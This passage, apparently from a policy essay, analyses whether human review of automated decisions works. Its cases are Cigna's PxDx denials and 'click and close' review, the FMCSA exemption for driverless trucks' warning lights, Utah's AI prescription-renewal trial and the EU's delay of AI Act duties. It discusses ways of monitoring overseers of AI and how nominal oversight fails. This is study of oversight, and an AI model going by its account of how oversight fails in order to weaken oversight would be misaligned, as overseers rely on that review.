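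But an insurer that can't afford to review a claim can pay it instead. Former executives said a proper denial costs a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without question. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It expected the change to produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Proper review would have cost more than that, so Cigna would have had no financial reason to start denying the test.

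Compliance cost protected patients in this case because it made small denials unprofitable, and it did not keep anyone from getting a service. Muney reasonably replies that everyone benefits when insurers stop paying for unnecessary care, and he believes PxDx saved billions. To know whether he is right that patients benefited too, Cigna would need someone to open the files and find out how many of the denied tests were necessary.

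### How workload targets produce nominal review

A company can get its reviewers to approve everything without telling them to, by setting a target they can't meet in any other way. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes the experience of Debby Day, who reviewed cases for Cigna for more than 15 years. Nurses, not software, made the recommendations she checked, but the pressures on a reviewer are much the same.

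Cigna's monthly spreadsheet gave each type of case a "handle time", which was four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. The reporters worked out a formula that reproduced 87% of the doctors' scores exactly:

score = cases handled × allotted time ÷ time worked

Under this formula, a doctor who spends ten minutes on each four-minute case scores 40%. Cigna put Day on an improvement plan that required at least 70%, which allows an average of 5.7 minutes for each such case. The score does not reflect whether a decision was right. Day asked how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, but nobody would tell her.

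Day was slow partly because she caught errors. One nurse had entered a mother's name instead of her newborn's on a request for an epilepsy evaluation. Another had recommended refusing an ultrasound of the neck when the injury was to the hip. Review is meant to catch such mistakes, but correcting them lowered her score. Day and another former doctor said that colleagues who kept up would paste in the nurse's prepared refusal and move on, a practice known as "click and close".

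Cigna disputes this account. It called Day a "disgruntled former employee", said it did not allow rubber-stamping, and said the handle times were averages of the time doctors actually took. It also said that it did not use the spreadsheet to evaluate doctors, although managers might consult it about "a significant outlier". Cigna said that denials take longer than approvals, but another former Cigna doctor said the opposite.

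The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people that supports part of Day's explanation. Participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. A busy reviewer will tend to agree with the AI if disagreeing takes ten minutes of research and agreeing takes one click.

A company can also set a target that directly penalizes reviewers for disagreeing with an algorithm. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used an algorithm to predict how many days of rehabilitation a patient would need. Internal documents show that in 2023 naviHealth wanted stays to be within 1% of the prediction, and staff who missed the target risked discipline, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. Such a target leaves employees little room to correct the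 algorithm, however carefully they read a patient's file.

Doctors' workloads vary so much that "a doctor reviewed it" is not very informative. A doctor at another insurer, Aetna, could rule on 10,000 cases a year, according to court testimony that ProPublica reported. That would allow about nine minutes per case, or 450 times the average time spent on a PxDx denial.

### What the law now requires of insurers

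A law that only requires a doctor to make the decision might not have stopped PxDx, since a doctor did sign each denial. California's stricter Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars AI from denying care on grounds of medical necessity. The licensed clinician who decides must consider the patient's own clinical history and circumstances, which a doctor cannot do without opening the file. Many of the state bills that insurers oppose are less specific about what the review must involve.

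The courts have not settled whether Cigna's reviews were lawful. Patients sued in California in 2023, and Cigna responded that they had presented no facts to show an illegal scheme (InsuranceNewsNet, *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*). In March 2025, a federal judge let part of the case proceed, which Courthouse News points out was not a ruling on the merits. The judge dismissed the claims of three plaintiffs whose cases, according to Cigna, had not gone through PxDx. Cigna (2025) has since denied in court that PxDx is an "algorithm". On 30 October 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent three million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

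Lawsuits like this are hard to bring because patients often can't prove that software handled their claim, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*. A rule requiring insurers to record what the reviewer saw, and for how long, would help patients more than another rule requiring a reviewer.

Appeals offer better evidence that people can correct mistakes. Medicare Advantage plans denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, counting denials made with and without AI. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that patients appealed about 12% of these denials and that the plans reversed more than 80% of those appealed. If an hour-long review costs €40 and corrects a mistake four times in five, it is worth the cost whenever a mistake does more than €50 of harm.

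The error rate among all denials is probably lower than the reversal rate on appeal, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal and some reversals may reflect new paperwork. But nobody rechecked the other 2.8 million denials. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. An insurer that relies on appeals to correct its errors will therefore keep most of the money it wrongly withholds.

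### Drop the duty or make it work?

A company and a patient may agree that human reviewers prevent little harm today, yet draw opposite conclusions. The company can argue that the duty to employ reviewers is a waste of money, while the patient can argue that the company should be made to review properly.

An experiment could help decide between them. A lender could randomly divide its applications into three groups. Software alone would decide the first, reviewers with their usual workload would check the second, and reviewers with ample time, full files and no speed target would check the third. Independent experts would then establish the right answers. If c stayed near zero in the third group, that would favour dropping the duty or replacing it with another safeguard. If c rose well above its level in the second group, the problem would be the working conditions.

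Better conditions can be worth paying for. Suppose that doubling the time per review raises the cost from €4 to €8 and c from 5% to 40%. The harm per error needed to justify review then falls from €4,000 to €1,000. Cutting costs can have the opposite effect. A company that gives its reviewers almost no time can't fairly cite their poor results as evidence that human review fails.

The experiment would not have to be very large. At an error rate of 2%, a group of 5,000 decisions contains about 100 errors, which is enough to distinguish a c of 40% from one of 5%, but not 5% from zero. Lenders would have to correct the mistakes they found in the first group and follow some loans for years to learn whether approving them was right.

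Companies can also monitor reviewers more cheaply. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software testing, recommends planting known errors, recording how many the reviewer catches, and comparing how often reviewers override the machine with how often it is wrong. Someone who never overrides a system with known errors isn't reviewing it. But a high override rate is weak evidence of good review, since the overrides may be mistakes. A fair test has to include correct decisions and count how many the reviewer wrongly overrides.

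Green wants government agencies to prove that human oversight works before they rely on it, rather than remove it and let algorithms run by themselves. Agencies would test the oversight first with laypeople, then with the professionals who will use the algorithm, and publish the results for democratic approval. If an agency could not show that people can oversee the algorithm and make better decisions with it, it could not have them make decisions together. This proposal weakens the argument of companies that quote his evidence to seek an exemption, because he would return high-stakes decisions that need discretion to human decision-makers. He does accept mostly automated decisions where the algorithm is trustworthy and little discretion is needed.

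Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing. They think developers use it to reassure people without explaining what the human does. They suggest asking how the person affects decisions and what evidence supports the claim, and they consider the claim likely to be humanwashing if no effect is evident. These are good questions to ask a company, but a missing study does not prove that a reviewer is useless. The paper does not measure what reviewers do, though its researchers plan to study them at work.

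Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that an outsider such as a regulator can't see whether a person is capable of overriding an AI, especially when the AI is usually right and the person rarely needs to. The outsider can see only that the company assigned and trained someone. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, proposes that providers promise to pay if their oversight fails. A provider with incompetent overseers would find this promise too expensive to make.

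The promised payment has to be large, because clients can't always prove a failure. If they can prove it half the time, a failure that costs €10,000 calls for a payment of at least €20,000. The provider must be able to afford it, and courts must be willing to enforce it. Bauer expects courts in the United States and Austria to enforce no more than the actual loss, which would make the payment too small. He knows of no court that has accepted preserving human skill as a reason to allow more. A bigger problem for consumers is that the payment would go to the client who bought the service, such as a bank, and not to the woman whom the bank refused.

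### A hearing and someone answerable

There are reasons besides accuracy to want a person involved. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, mention dignity, legitimacy and accountability, though they add that human oversight doesn't solve every problem. Green argues that some decisions require judgement about an individual's circumstances, and that people can't properly contest a decision if they can't find out how it was made. A loan applicant, for example, might reasonably want to explain her parental leave to a person even if the refusal turns out to be right.

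The break-even rule leaves out the value of a hearing and an explanation, though one could add a term for it. But a loan applicant gets a hearing only if the reviewer listens to her, and an explanation only if the reviewer understands the decision, so a clerk who silently approves her refusal gives her neither. Because most people who get their loan don't need a hearing, an appeal rule can provide these benefits at a much lower cost than compulsory sign-off, provided that people know about it and can use it easily.

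Nominal review can even cause harm by misleading people about how a decision was made. Teodorescu and colleagues note that people are more likely to trust an AI system if they know a human is involved. That trust is misplaced if the human never looks at the case. Van Terheyden's denial letter carried a doctor's signature and said his test was not "medically necessary", which suggested that a doctor had considered whether it was.

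The signature also made that doctor look like the person responsible. She did choose to sign, and doctors have their own professional duties. But she had not designed the software, written the list of diagnoses or decided to send claims to her in batches. A law that holds people answerable for such a denial should cover the executives who made those decisions, and it can do so whether or not a doctor signs each letter.

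## Waivers and trials: when another safeguard replaces the human

Some companies offer to replace the person with another safeguard. US trucking law has a formal test of equivalent safety for such offers. Between 2023 and 2026, one request about the reflective triangles that drivers set out around a stopped truck led to a refusal, a lawsuit, four temporary waivers and finally a five-year exemption.

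### The triangle rule and the way out of it

The driver of a stopped truck must set out three warning devices within ten minutes, one about 10 feet behind the truck, one 100 feet behind it and one 100 feet in front, according to Land Line's *Aurora deployment prompts questions about warning device regulation* (2025). (Land Line is the magazine of OOIDA, a truck drivers' association that opposed the exemption.) Near a curve or the crest of a hill, the driver must place a device 100 to 500 feet away, towards whatever blocks the view. A car at 70 miles per hour covers about 100 feet a second, so the furthest device gives the car's driver roughly one to five seconds of extra warning.

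In 2023, Waymo and Aurora asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the US trucking regulator, to let self-driving trucks use flashing amber lights on the cab instead of the warning devices a driver must place around a stopped truck. They wrote that a truck with nobody aboard could not feasibly comply, that the rule would impede driverless deployment, and that the alternatives to an exemption were unnecessarily costly. These claims appear in *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation*, the notice in which FMCSA decided the request.

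FMCSA may grant an exemption only if safety would "likely" be at least as high as it would be without the exemption. The company must supply the evidence, including an analysis of the safety effects and the measures it would take instead. It must also explain why it needs the exemption, but need cannot make up for a worse safeguard. If the lights protected motorists half as well as triangles, the companies would fail the test however much the rule cost them.

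The evidence also has to match the request. In an earlier case, a company called Intellistop wanted an exemption for a device that makes a truck's brake lights pulse. According to the D.C. Circuit (2023), a federal appeals court, FMCSA objected that most of Intellistop's research tested pulsing lights added to steady brake lights, while Intellistop wanted to replace the steady ones.

### Two studies without a bare truck

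Waymo sponsored a study by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, which tested 48 drivers on a closed track, half in daylight and half at night. The drivers came upon a stopped truck on the shoulder, in their lane, or on the shoulder after a curve. The researchers concluded that participants preferred the lights to triangles as a sign of a stopped truck. Aurora parked a truck beside Interstate 45 in Texas and used sensors to record how the drivers of more than 7,000 passing vehicles reacted, without their knowing about the study. Aurora reported that similar proportions of drivers reacted to the lights and to the triangles, at similar distances.

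FMCSA refused the exemption in December 2024. Its best criticism was that neither study included a stopped truck with no warning device, so the results could not show whether both devices worked or neither did. Suppose 60% of motorists move over for triangles and 61% for lights. If only 20% would move over for a truck with no device, both devices work well. But if 60% would move over anyway, neither device does anything, and the lights' equivalence to triangles is no evidence that they work.

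The tests also produced little data. Aurora tested four types of road, by day and by night, for eight minutes with each device, or about 64 minutes of flashing lights in total. Motorists reacted slightly more often to the lights overall, but less often in five of the eight settings. In Waymo's daytime test after a curve, 9 of 12 drivers detected and recognised the truck with lights, compared with 12 of 12 for triangles. FMCSA called this significantly worse, which overstates the difference. If the two devices were equally visible and three drivers missed the truck by chance, all three would be in the group with lights about 11% of the time. However, the test was also too small to show that the lights work as well as triangles.

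Curves were a concern because the lights are on the cab, at the front of a long vehicle, while a driver can walk back and place a triangle where approaching motorists will see it. FMCSA also noticed that people rather than software had switched on the lights in both studies, so the companies had no evidence that a self-driving truck would do so in time.

The request was also very broad, covering every company running such trucks anywhere in the country and "any configuration of similar effectiveness". FMCSA objected that it could not monitor unspecified companies using unspecified lights, and invited Waymo and Aurora to submit a narrower request.

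FMCSA recorded the cost claim in its summary of the application but did not mention it again in its reasons. It did not dispute that the alternatives were expensive or ask for figures, and it did not need to, because the test compares only levels of safety.

### Aurora's stopgap

Waymo had left trucking in July 2023, according to FreightWaves' *Regulators deny roadside warning exemption for autonomous trucks*. Aurora sued, and its president, Fisher (2025), argued in *Standing Up for Safety* that no research showed that warning triangles improved safety and that many drivers had been killed while putting them out. She also wrote that Aurora could still comply without the exemption when it launched its driverless trucks in April.

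That is an awkward statement from a company that had told the regulator compliance was not feasible. Reason's *The Trump Administration Waives Obscure Safety Rule Blocking Driverless Trucks* (2025) calls the rule a de facto ban, but Aurora began driverless runs between Dallas and Houston on 27 April 2025 with the rule still in force. A spokesperson told Land Line that Aurora also had self-driving trucks with people aboard, often about ten minutes away, and that one of these could stop and set out the triangles. Aurora therefore had a workaround, though it may not satisfy a rule that requires the triangles to be out within ten minutes in every case.

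The cost of this workaround grows with the length of road and the hours of service, not with the number of driverless trucks. The route is about 240 miles long. If a crewed truck covers ten miles in ten minutes and has to approach from behind, Aurora needs one every ten miles in each direction, or 48 in all, whether it runs fifty driverless trucks on the route or five thousand. The cost per driverless truck therefore falls as a route gets busier and rises when the company opens new routes.

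This makes the companies' cost claim more plausible for a national network than for a single highway in Texas. Aurora expects to have 30,000 driverless trucks by 2030, according to Land Line's *Expect to see more driverless trucks in 2027* (2026). But neither the application nor the refusal included a cost for crewed trucks, and a company that already runs them for other reasons should count only the extra cost of the detours.

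Aurora also had a reason besides the rule to keep people in the cab. In May 2025, it put someone back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, a truck manufacturer, according to Land Line's *Aurora says DOT has approved its warning device exemption* (2025).

### The regulator changes its mind

In October 2025, FMCSA gave Aurora a three-month waiver, and Aurora said it would withdraw its lawsuit. A waiver must meet the same safety test as an exemption, serve the public interest, and cover something unique and limited in scope for at most three months. The agency granted successive waivers until October 2026, so the temporary relief lasted a year.

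The conditions in FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2025) were much tighter than the original request. The lights had to be at least 100 inches above the ground, meet an engineering standard for brightness and have a backup power source. Trucks had to stay mainly on interstate highways and could not carry passengers or hazardous materials. Other companies could join only after notifying the agency and certifying that they would comply. Each company had to report crashes within five days and, at the end of each term, report its mileage, stops and any faults.

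In a letter granting the third waiver, FMCSA (2026) addressed its earlier refusal almost point by point. Much of its reasoning is convincing. Exact specifications resolve the objection to unspecified lights, and interstates have fewer sharp curves. The agency could also now see which companies were using the lights and with what results.

FMCSA was less convincing about the two studies, which were the same as before. It now pointed to the better overall result for lights in Aurora's study and called the differences on straight roads, which were less than 0.4 percent, immaterial. It also said that nobody knew how much safety the existing rule provided, and that without that information the studies reasonably supported a waiver.

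FMCSA did not know whether warning devices affect motorists' behaviour at all. In January 2025, less than two weeks after publishing its refusal, it announced plans for an experiment with 256 drivers to find out (FMCSA, 2025). An equivalence test requires a substitute to match the level of safety without the exemption, and a regulator that does not know that level cannot really calculate whether the substitute reaches it. The result then depends on which side loses when evidence is missing, which was the companies in 2024 and the critics of the lights in 2026.

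FMCSA could defend the change by pointing to the new conditions, which reduced the risks. But the Trump administration had also taken office in between, and the agency now included "commercial deployment" among the reasons a waiver served the public interest. The law allows commercial arguments under the public-interest requirement, but a company must still pass the separate safety test.

### Ten hours of flashing lights

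During the first waiver, Aurora ran 34 trucks fitted with the lights for more than 500,000 miles, according to FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), the notice of Aurora's new application. The lights were on for nearly ten hours in total. Aurora reported no faults and no collisions involving its stopped trucks.

The 500,000 miles are almost irrelevant because the lights matter only when a truck has stopped. Ten hours without a crash shows that the lights usually came on and stayed on, but almost nothing about whether they prevent crashes. With 95% confidence, T hours without a crash rule out only rates above about 3/T crashes per hour. Ten hours therefore rule out only rates above about one crash every three hours and twenty minutes.

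Suppose motorists hit a stopped truck marked by triangles once every 10,000 hours (an invented figure). If lights made a crash ten times as likely, Aurora would still have had a 99% chance of no crash in its ten hours. It would need about 15,000 hours without a crash to rule out a doubling of the risk. At the rate of use during the first waiver, a fleet of 3,000 trucks would take more than four years to accumulate those hours. Even if lights were exactly as safe as triangles, there would probably be a crash or two in that time, and Aurora would then need more data.

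Better evidence was available for much less effort. Aurora's roadside study had recorded about 55 vehicles a minute because it measured motorists' reactions rather than crashes. Repeating its eight settings with a truck without either device would have taken about an hour of recording. FMCSA could have made this a condition of the first waiver and added tests on a few sharper curves and in rain. Reactions are only a stand-in for crashes, but they could have shown whether either device had any effect.

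### Five years of relief

Aurora applied in April 2026 for a five-year exemption. It had 109 trucks and expected its fleet to grow into the thousands in that time. The Fraternal Order of Police (2026), a police association, supported the change. According to Land Line's *OOIDA pokes holes in driverless truck exemption request* (2026), OOIDA objected that the research did not cover the curves, hills, weather and breakdowns that trucks encounter across the country. OOIDA wanted a backup for when complex systems fail, such as a warning triangle, which still works when a truck has lost all power and cannot flash its lights.

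After receiving more than 400 comments, FMCSA granted the exemption on 7 October 2026, until 7 October 2031. Its reply to one objection shows how far the burden of proof had moved since 2024, when it counted the companies' silence about overturned trucks against them. Critics had asked what would happen if a truck lay on its side. The agency's answer, quoted in Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026), was that triangles can also fall over, that drivers may misplace them or be too badly hurt to set them out, and that it had no data suggesting that lights fail more often.

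The answer is still sensible, within limits. A fair comparison has to include the times when drivers don't put out triangles, and drivers who do put them out risk being hit. The lights can also start sooner, because they must come on within five minutes of a stop, while a driver has ten minutes to put out triangles, according to The Trucker's *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (2026). FMCSA thought that human drivers might benefit from the lights too, and suggested considering this in a future change to the general rule, which would remove the need for exemptions.

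Companies must report crashes within five calendar days and file annual reports. The waivers allowed FMCSA to end a company's relief if it broke the conditions, if safety fell below the earlier level, or if continuing would conflict with the law's aims. US law gives similar grounds for revoking a five-year exemption. The first ground, broken conditions, is easy to apply, but the second, reduced safety, again depends on how safe triangles are, which is unknown. The agency would therefore have trouble proving that safety had fallen unless crashes were frequent or obviously caused by the lights. It could make the revocation rule much more useful by finishing its 256-driver study and using the results to set a numerical threshold.

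Road users will probably find it hard to get a court to do this job, because the risk to each motorist is tiny, even if it adds up across a country. Kostas Giannoulias, who drives a cargo van in Texas and Oklahoma, challenged the earlier waivers in September 2026. According to Land Line, FMCSA replied that his fear of running into a broken-down truck was too speculative for him to sue. On 5 October, the court refused to suspend the waiver. Giannoulias asked it to reconsider the same day, citing internal material that he said came from an Aurora employee, and Aurora asked the court to seal that material.

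The exemption is good evidence that a regulator can replace a human task with a machine without abandoning the rule's purpose, but poor evidence for removing human oversight of AI. Setting out triangles is a physical task, and a lamp does the same job in another way. The person who sets them out isn't checking whether the truck's software was right to stop. A loan officer who notices that a low credit score comes from parental leave is making that kind of check, and a lamp can't replace her.

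### Utah lets software renew prescriptions

A trial in Utah comes much closer to suspending human judgement. An AI system from Doctronic, a health technology company, can renew prescriptions that a licensed professional has already issued. State and federal laws don't technically allow this, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signalled that it did not plan to intervene. Utah can suspend only its own law, so the trial also depends on the FDA not intervening, and the FDA could presumably change its position.

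Under Utah's AI law, a "regulatory mitigation agreement" is a contract that sets up a regulatory sandbox for one company. It can provide for compensation to users, civil fines and time to correct violations, according to the National Law Review. Doctronic's published agreement with the state's AI office and professional licensing division runs for 12 months (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026).

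In a Utah trial, an AI system renews prescriptions online. The patient confirms that she is in the state and answers clinical questions while the system checks her prescription history. If it finds no problem, it can send the renewal to a pharmacy. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the trial covers 190 common drugs and excludes pain medication, ADHD drugs and injections. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, after which the AI handles that class by itself. In April 2026, the state said that every recommendation still went to a doctor, so early headlines about prescribing without doctors were premature.

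The state has published five months of results, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026) reports as percentages. For every 1,000 requests, they come to this:

| What the AI recommended | What the doctor thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Renewal was appropriate | 655 |
| Renew | More information needed, such as a lab result | 65 |
| Send to a doctor | The AI was right to ask | 193 |
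| Send to a doctor | The AI was too cautious | 87 |

Once doctors stop reviewing the AI's renewals, they will see 280 of the 1,000 requests, nearly three-quarters fewer. But the 65 patients whose doctor wanted more information will get their drugs without it. These aren't necessarily errors. A lab result might change nothing, and a second doctor who checked a colleague's renewals would also disagree with some of them. The state would need to know how often doctors disagree with each other to judge whether the AI's 9% disagreement rate is worse than normal practice. It would also need to know what happened to patients, since agreement with a doctor doesn't directly measure their health.

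The 91% agreement rate may also overstate how well the AI performs. Doctors judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. If that information left out a new symptom, the doctor might not learn about it and would agree with the AI. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, said that a patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician then works out whether the drug is causing it (quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*).

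The state knew about the information problem. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to require access to a patient's health record from an in-person provider. It compared the benefits of that access with the information American clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. This is the right comparison for a test of equivalent safety, because without Doctronic a patient may get a hurried doctor with an incomplete file, or no renewal at all.

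Reviewing 250 renewals per class can expose common problems but not rare ones. Even if doctors found no problems in the 250, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%. The threshold that Becker's Hospital Review describes is based only on the number of renewals reviewed. A safer threshold would also state how much disagreement between doctors and the AI would keep doctors involved. Before the trial, Doctronic told the state that its AI had matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. That was a different task, so the later 91% doesn't contradict it, but the gap shows why a state should want results from the actual service.

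### What the doctors objected to

The medical profession's main complaint was that Utah had started the trial without consulting it first. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in April that it had learned of the state's 6 January agreement with Doctronic only after it was made. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, which asked the state to suspend the trial. They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision because a doctor has to look for side effects and new drug interactions and check that the medicine still works.

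The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) followed a day later. The state pointed out that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation and that the AI could not start a prescription, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. This is a good answer to the fear that the trial was already dangerous, but it does not address the board's objection to the stage at which the review stops.

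Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, worries that once customers accept an AI system, its vendor can change it substantially with much less scrutiny, TechTarget reports. This problem could outlast the trial, since doctors who reviewed 250 renewals by one version of the software have not reviewed any by the next. Mello also found the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if a prescribing error injures a patient. The company has malpractice insurance for the AI, which should help an injured patient but does not settle how much blame a court would assign to the company.

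Cost matters more here than it did with the triangles. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal. Suppose, for illustration, that a doctor costs $150 an hour and spends five minutes on each review. Each review then costs $12.50, so having a doctor check every renewal would make the service unviable at its present price. If doctors review only the 28% of cases that the AI passes on, the average cost falls to $3.50 per request, which is below the fee.

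But the company sets the price, which Becker's Hospital Review reports is temporary. Some patients would gladly pay $15 to avoid an appointment, while others might go without their medicine. The state could learn how patients would respond by varying the fee during the trial. For now, the results cover how the AI's decisions compare with doctors' decisions, not whether the business could survive with doctors involved.

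If the agreement's 12 months began on the date the board gives, it will expire in early January 2027 unless the state renews it. Doctronic has also talked to officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri.

### The proposed federal sandbox

The trucking and prescription exemptions each depended on a regulator that already had the power to make exceptions to its rules. The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would create such a power across the US government. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, and has not become law.

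Under the bill, an AI company would apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for a waiver or modification of federal rules that hinder it. It would have to explain the risks to health, safety and people's finances, and how it would reduce those risks. The agency responsible for the rule would normally have 90 days to decide. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for a total of ten years.

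The bill would let the White House office overrule an agency that refused a waiver. If it had been law in December 2024, Aurora could have appealed to that office instead of going to court. This might correct an agency that is too cautious, but the appeal would go to people who know less about trucks than FMCSA. The bill's test is also looser than a requirement of equivalent safety, because a company could argue that the benefits outweigh the remaining risks. A lender, for example, could justify wrongly refusing more applicants by pointing to faster loans for everyone else.

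### What a trial should measure and when it should stop

The two existing cases put the burden of proof in different places and end in different ways:

| | Warning lights on trucks | Prescription renewals in Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to show what | The company must show that the lights are likely to be at least as safe as triangles | The state and the company negotiate the terms, and doctors' reviews then supply evidence |
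| What the regulator measures | Crashes, use of the lights and faults | How often doctors agree with the AI |
| What ends the relief | Five years pass, the company breaks the conditions, or safety falls | Twelve months pass without a renewal, or the state ends the trial under the contract |

The trucking test is stricter on paper because it requires proof first, but Utah learned more about the human task it wanted to replace. Utah kept doctors working beside the AI and recorded where they disagreed, while FMCSA approved the lights without finding out how well the triangles work. A trial that begins with the person still in place provides a baseline, and the company can start serving customers while it collects the evidence.

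Such a trial is weakest once the human reviewer is removed, because it stops producing evidence of the reviewer's value. A regulator can avoid this by requiring human review of a random sample. If Doctronic's AI renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year and doctors checked 5% of them, the 5,000 reviews would be enough to estimate the rate of disagreement to within about one percentage point. At $12.50 a review, this would add an average of about 63 cents to each renewal. The same sample would also reveal a decline in performance after a software update, which addresses part of Mello's concern.

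Before the results come in, the regulator should also decide what result would end the trial. For example, it could bring back full review for any class of drugs where doctors wanted more information in over 10% of the AI's renewals. Without such a limit, once a company has thousands of customers, it will argue, perhaps correctly, that ending the trial would harm them.

Who bears the risk also matters. Doctronic's patients choose to use its service, and a state can require that they know what they are agreeing to. Motorists who encounter a driverless truck have made no such choice, so a regulator has more reason to demand proof in advance and to make the company compensate anyone it harms.

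## The European Union's answer: postponing the duty

In July 2026, the European Union delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by up to sixteen months. The duties stay in the law but bind nobody until a later date. While it lasts, a postponement is a generous exemption, because it releases every company at once and requires no evidence from any of them. Aurora, by contrast, had to specify its lights and report its stops to get its waivers.

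### How the delay became law

In July 2025, the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the European Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. The Commission publicly refused. A narrower complaint about timing had more success. EAIF (2025), a position paper for European AI companies, called the Act's timetable ambitious and said the technical standards for high-risk systems were unlikely to be ready.

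The European Commission changed its position on 19 November. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a package of amendments to the Act, proposed that the high-risk rules wait for standards or other guidance. Once the Commission confirmed that these were available, the rules would apply after six months to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and after twelve months to AI in regulated products. Without that confirmation, the rules would still apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

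Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Parliament's negotiators reached a deal with the Council, which represents national governments, on 7 May. The resulting law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties for hiring and credit systems were due to start.

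The final text drops the link to standards and keeps the two latest dates. Listed uses gain sixteen months and products gain twelve, so companies got less than the two years they had first asked for. But the fixed dates can still give them more time than the Commission's proposal would have. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 October 2026 that the standards were ready, its proposal would have started the duties for hiring and credit on 1 April 2027, eight months earlier than the law now does. If the standards are late again, however, companies get no extra time. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises them not to plan on a further extension.

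The long uncertainty put careful companies at a disadvantage. In December 2025, the law firm William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025) recommended that clients keep preparing, because nobody knew whether the amendments would pass. The advice was sensible, but companies that followed it paid for compliance by August 2026, while rivals that gambled on a delay put off the expense.

### Article 14 did not change

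The regulation makes 43 numbered amendments to the AI Act, and none of them changes Article 14 or Article 26. Providers must still design systems that people can understand, override and stop, and deployers must still assign competent people to oversee them. Companies therefore won a delay but no reduction in the human oversight the Act requires for listed uses.

Some of the surrounding rules did change. The Commission must now issue guidelines on Article 26 as well as on Article 14. The guidelines could help companies that worry about duties that may not apply to them, such as the industrial firm with more than 4,000 applications.

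Article 4, which has applied since February 2025, used to require companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. The Commission wanted to require only that governments encourage companies to do this. The legislators kept a duty on companies but weakened it. Companies must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Until December 2027, the AI Act requires nothing more of a bank concerning the competence of a loan officer who uses scoring software.

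### Which reasons concern human oversight?

The regulation's recitals, the numbered explanations that precede its articles, say the duty was delayed because standards and guidance were late and the national authorities meant to enforce the Act were set up late. Both problems could make compliance more expensive. The recitals mention no difficulty specific to human oversight, although some of the general reasons affect it.

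The missing standards are the clearest reason for delay, because a provider has to make oversight "effective" and nobody has settled how to tell whether it is. But the recitals describe the standards as technical solutions for providers, and much of Article 26 concerns the deployer's staff. A bank doesn't need a technical standard to choose a competent officer, give her the power to reverse a refusal, or tell applicants that it uses an AI system. Good instructions from the provider would help with the first two, but the bank could start without them. The legislators could have let these duties begin in August 2026 and delayed only the design requirements, but they postponed both together.

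The lack of authorities is a weaker reason for delay. Without them, nobody can investigate a bank with incompetent overseers, but competent ones are no harder to hire. A shortage of the outside bodies that check some systems before sale under the Act could also keep products off the market. But among the listed uses, only biometric systems can currently need such a check, so the shortage does not explain a delay for hiring or credit systems.

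The cost argument in the recitals is about the expense of complying too early, which is different from the expense of paying people to supervise AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that a provider spends €100,000 on tools for overseers in 2026 and another €60,000 rebuilding them when the standard arrives. Waiting would avoid the €60,000 of wasted work. The hypothetical lender that reviews a sample of its decisions for €238,000 a year could also save about €317,000 over sixteen months, but only by leaving applicants without those reviews. Its yearly cost will be just as high when the duty starts.

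### Machinery left and medical devices stayed

Many industry groups wanted exemptions as well as more time. According to Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, they argued that products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, machinery and toys, should not also have to comply with the AI Act. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that disagreement over these products delayed the deal, which negotiators had hoped to reach in late April.

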